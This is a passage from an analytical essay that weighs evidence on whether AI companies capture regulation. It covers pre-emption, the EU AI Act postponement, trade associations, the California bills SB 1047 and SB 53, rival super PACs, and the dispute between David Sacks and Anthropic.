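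The evidence that companies influenced policy is more mixed. Companies asked for pre-emption in March 2025 and Trump ordered a push for it nine months later, but that timing does not show that the companies caused his decision. Trump had his own reasons to want light regulation, and LawAI calls Obernolte a longtime advocate of pre-emption. Cimino also said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. An AI bill might therefore need to include pre-emption to pass, whatever the companies wanted.

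Successive drafts of a bill would be better evidence of influence. The case would be strong if Congress replaced the FRONTIER Act's stronger provisions with wording from a company's draft, and records of meetings or staff accounts linked the change to the company's lobbying. Anthropic has offered Congress a draft, but Congress has not enacted it.

### Postponing the EU AI Act

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause in duties under the EU AI Act that had not yet taken effect. The pause would cover both general-purpose models and "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Many of these companies use AI in their business but do not develop general-purpose models.

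The Commission refused at first, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as planned. In November, it proposed postponing the high-risk duties. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. Duties for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to August 2028. The companies thus got at most 16 of the 24 months they wanted for high-risk uses.

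The delay means that job applicants and borrowers will wait longer for the Act's protection. Companies asked for it, but so did Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, who called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The Commission also had a practical reason, because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. The postponement would be a good candidate for capture if companies had caused it by deliberately slowing the work on those standards. R16 suspected some might slow the work, but that remark is not enough to show that this happened.

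### Were the interviewees wrong?

The later requests do not contradict what the interviewees said about companies in early 2024. There were few state AI laws to override at the time. A California senator introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, while Wei was still interviewing, and Colorado passed its broad AI law that May. The EU had not yet formally adopted the AI Act, so companies had no duties under it to postpone.

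The absence of pre-emption from the interviews is a finding about early 2024, since Wei and colleagues did not offer their results as a forecast. Showing that the interviewees had missed something would require evidence that companies were already asking for pre-emption then, and the submissions of March 2025 came a year too late to provide it.

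## Do frontier developers want something different from other firms?

The 2024 study does not answer this directly, because it has no separate category for frontier developers, the companies that build frontier models. In the preprint, Wei and colleagues sort the companies and groups that interviewees mentioned into eight kinds of actor:

| Kind of actor | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Build AI models or products | OpenAI |
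| Deployers | Put AI products or services into use | A bank with an AI help desk |
| Cloud companies | Provide computing over the internet | Amazon Web Services |
| Data and input providers | Supply developers with datasets, labelling or technical services | Scale AI |
| Hardware producers | Make computing hardware | Nvidia |
| Hired lobbyists | Lobby for the others for a fee | A Washington lobbying firm |
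| Industry groups | Bring the others together as members | NetChoice |
| Venture capital | Funds young developers and deployers | Andreessen Horowitz |

When an interviewee named a company, the team recoded it into one of the eight categories. For example (these examples are not from the study), OpenAI and a start-up that sells a legal chatbot would both count as developers, while Google could be a developer, a deployer or a cloud company. The team then counted how many interviews mentioned each category. The counts show which kinds of actor interviewees thought were influencing policy, but not what those actors wanted.

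R12, the think-tank leader, warned against treating industry as "monolithic", because companies join policy debates with different motives. Wei and colleagues agree that companies want different and sometimes opposing outcomes, but they do not say which types of company want which outcomes.

Chip exports are a later example of firms wanting opposing policies. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) argued that the real risk to the American lead in AI was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips". Nvidia, which makes such chips, has publicly criticised limits on selling them to China. Export limits take customers away from a chip maker, but they leave an American developer's Chinese competitors with less computing power.

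### Trade associations

R15 and R16, both at EU think tanks, said that larger corporations may have more control over a trade association's decisions. R7 called "industry consensus" by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to industry. If all three are right, a few large companies could have their position presented to legislators as the view of the whole industry. But the largest members of a technology association are not necessarily frontier developers.

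In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. The trade associations CTA and Chamber of Progress were lobbying against it at the time, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. A legislator who heard only from the associations would not have known that a company the bill was written to regulate supported it. The associations' opposition fits R1's remark that trade associations generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI, although two associations and one bill are limited evidence.

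Associations also make it harder to know what their members want. A company can support regulation in its own name while paying an association that lobbies against it. This may be one reason why many companies are less supportive of regulation in private than in public, according to press reports cited in the study.

### Why would a company support regulation?

Interviewees said that companies do occasionally ask for regulation, and four of them gave different explanations.

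R6, the policy analyst, thought some companies sincerely agreed that protecting public health and safety should be a priority. R12 accepted that some support was genuine but thought others with more selfish goals could co-opt it, intentionally or not. For example, one developer might call for safety tests because it worries about accidents, and another might then lobby for a version that only its own models pass.

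R13, the grantmakers, said some large companies may support regulation when a competitor is doing something unpopular, for instance with consumers' data. Apple's 2018 call for a federal privacy law would fit, since Apple makes most of its money from devices and Facebook was then being criticized for mishandling its users' data.

R2, the former congressional staffer, thought large companies may want to turn what they already do into law. Compliance would then cost them little extra, while their competitors would have to "be operating at that level" too.

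These motives can be hard to tell apart. A company that tests its models because it fears an accident will want other companies to test theirs, and so will a company that merely wants its competitors to bear the same cost. It would be more telling if a company supported a rule that required it to do something expensive that it does not already do.

### Rules as a barrier to competitors

None of the four explanations quite matches Stigler's, which is about keeping newcomers out. Yet Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI governance mean only Stigler's version when they say "regulatory capture". Three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy against competitors, and two of them gave reasons to doubt that it was happening.

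R9, the think-tank executive, said that AI companies were not trying to build such barriers because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. A company with no profitable market has little to protect. That reason no longer holds. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Anthropic's had reached $65 billion by August, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026).

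In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. This gives Anthropic a motive to seek barriers to entry, but whether it acts on it depends on which rules it asks for.

R11, the economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". If complying with a law costs $10 million per model, it adds 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run, so a company that can afford the run can afford to comply. But for a company that spends $5 million adapting a model someone else released for free, the same law triples the cost.

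Many companies now work in the second way. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because they are cheap and work well. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, is quoted in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) as saying that the coding start-up Cursor and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. R11's argument still holds for companies that train frontier models from scratch, but not for companies like these.

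A restriction on Chinese open models could therefore be a serious barrier. Sacks said that treating them as tainted by intellectual property theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". Amodei's stated position is milder. Kahn reports that he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks. The House chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work for security reasons, so Congress could restrict them even if no developer asked it to.

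Another argument against applying Stigler's account to AI is historical. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for new rules to keep out competitors, and large ones have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), however, warns that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public may expose it to capture, because they need expertise that the dominant companies supply. Both could be right, since a company that never asked for a law can still shape it once legislators decide to write it.

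### Two California bills

Frontier developers disagreed over SB 1047, the 2024 bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive models. OpenAI opposed it and said that such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also training frontier models, supported it.

Anthropic was somewhere in between. It asked for changes, and in August 2024 the bill's sponsor adopted several, including one that removed the state attorney general's power to sue a developer for negligent safety practices before a disaster had happened. Amodei then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that "we are not certain of this", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). A company that supports a bill may thus have weakened it first, which is closer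 to what most interviewees feared than to Stigler's account. The governor vetoed the bill, so no capture resulted.

Amodei later told KQED that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its precise tests could quickly have gone out of date. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies on disclosure instead. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and they face penalties if they don't follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing powerful new models, and the law protects whistleblowers.

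In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and would create a "level playing field". R2 gave a very similar explanation. In December, Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company had been publishing a safety policy since 2023, so much of the work was presumably already done.

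Anthropic argued for a level playing field on safety grounds, saying that without a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also wanted the bill to make developers give more detail about their tests and to let regulators update the rules. Those additions would burden Anthropic too, so they are some evidence for R6's view that a company can mean what it says about safety, though not strong evidence, because a company risks little by suggesting a stricter rule in a blog post. The federal bill that Anthropic drafted a year later was weaker than its own published policy proposals.

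SB 53 fits Stigler's theory poorly. Its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption to protect start-ups. Any competitors it burdens are therefore mostly other very large companies, many of which already did much of what the law requires.

### The political committees

The split between frontier developers also appears in American elections, where super PACs have formed two rival networks. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

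Leading the Future began in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Fortune (2025) reported. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million.

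Anthropic itself has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit associated with the network. Anthropic (2026) says that the nonprofit can use both donations only for public education and policy work, and not to influence any candidate's election. Many people nevertheless took this for election money. Bloomberg's headline when Anthropic announced the first $20 million in February 2026 was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The donations may still help candidates indirectly by freeing other donors' money for campaigns, although tax rules limit the share of its spending that such a nonprofit can devote to elections.

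The networks' biggest fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a co-author of a law it disliked but did not get a clear opponent of regulation in his place.

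Most of the Republicans that either network backed lost in the general election. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The spending is better evidence of what the donors want than of regulatory capture. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) describes it as a bet that donors will be able to influence the AI bills that Congress is drafting.

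Brockman and his wife, Anna, donated as individuals, so this is not simply a conflict between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has since proposed a federal law with risk evaluations and outside audits, which would not be light regulation. The company's position may differ from its president's, or OpenAI may want less regulation in practice than it asks for in public. Still, Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) called Anthropic an outlier in the industry, because its peers had backed committees that favour innovation and oppose a patchwork of state rules.

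### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

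Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei pointed to the exemption in SB 53 and wrote that harming the tens of thousands of start-ups that buy Anthropic's models "makes no sense for us".

The exemption is a good answer in the case of SB 53. The point about customers is weaker, because a start-up that buys Anthropic's models is in a different position from one that trains a competing model or adapts a free one. A company that grows quickly can also outgrow an exemption. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

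Sacks's claim about the states is hard to believe as it stands. The 781 state bills that OpenAI had counted by March 2025 covered many subjects, and one company is unlikely to have been the main cause of them all.

The two men argued again in August 2026. After the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote on X that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks warned that a federal AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI" (the DMV is the state office that issues driving licences), with long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn, who reports the exchange, compares AI rules with food safety rules. Big restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The public is also better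 off with the food safety rules, so they would not be capture under the study's definition.

Wei and colleagues warned about accusations like Sacks's in 2024. They question whether some claims of regulatory capture are sincere, particularly when companies make accusations that seem to serve their own interests. Their examples include Andreessen Horowitz's evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry and statements by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups, gains from lighter rules, as do companies that release or host open models.

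Sacks was a government official when he first accused Anthropic, but he is also a venture capitalist, so the same caution applies to him. His interest does not make him wrong, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in denying the charge. Anthropic's policy requests are a better test of the charge than either side's interests. A request to exempt small developers counts against it, while a request for costly licences for every developer, including those that adapt free models, would support it.
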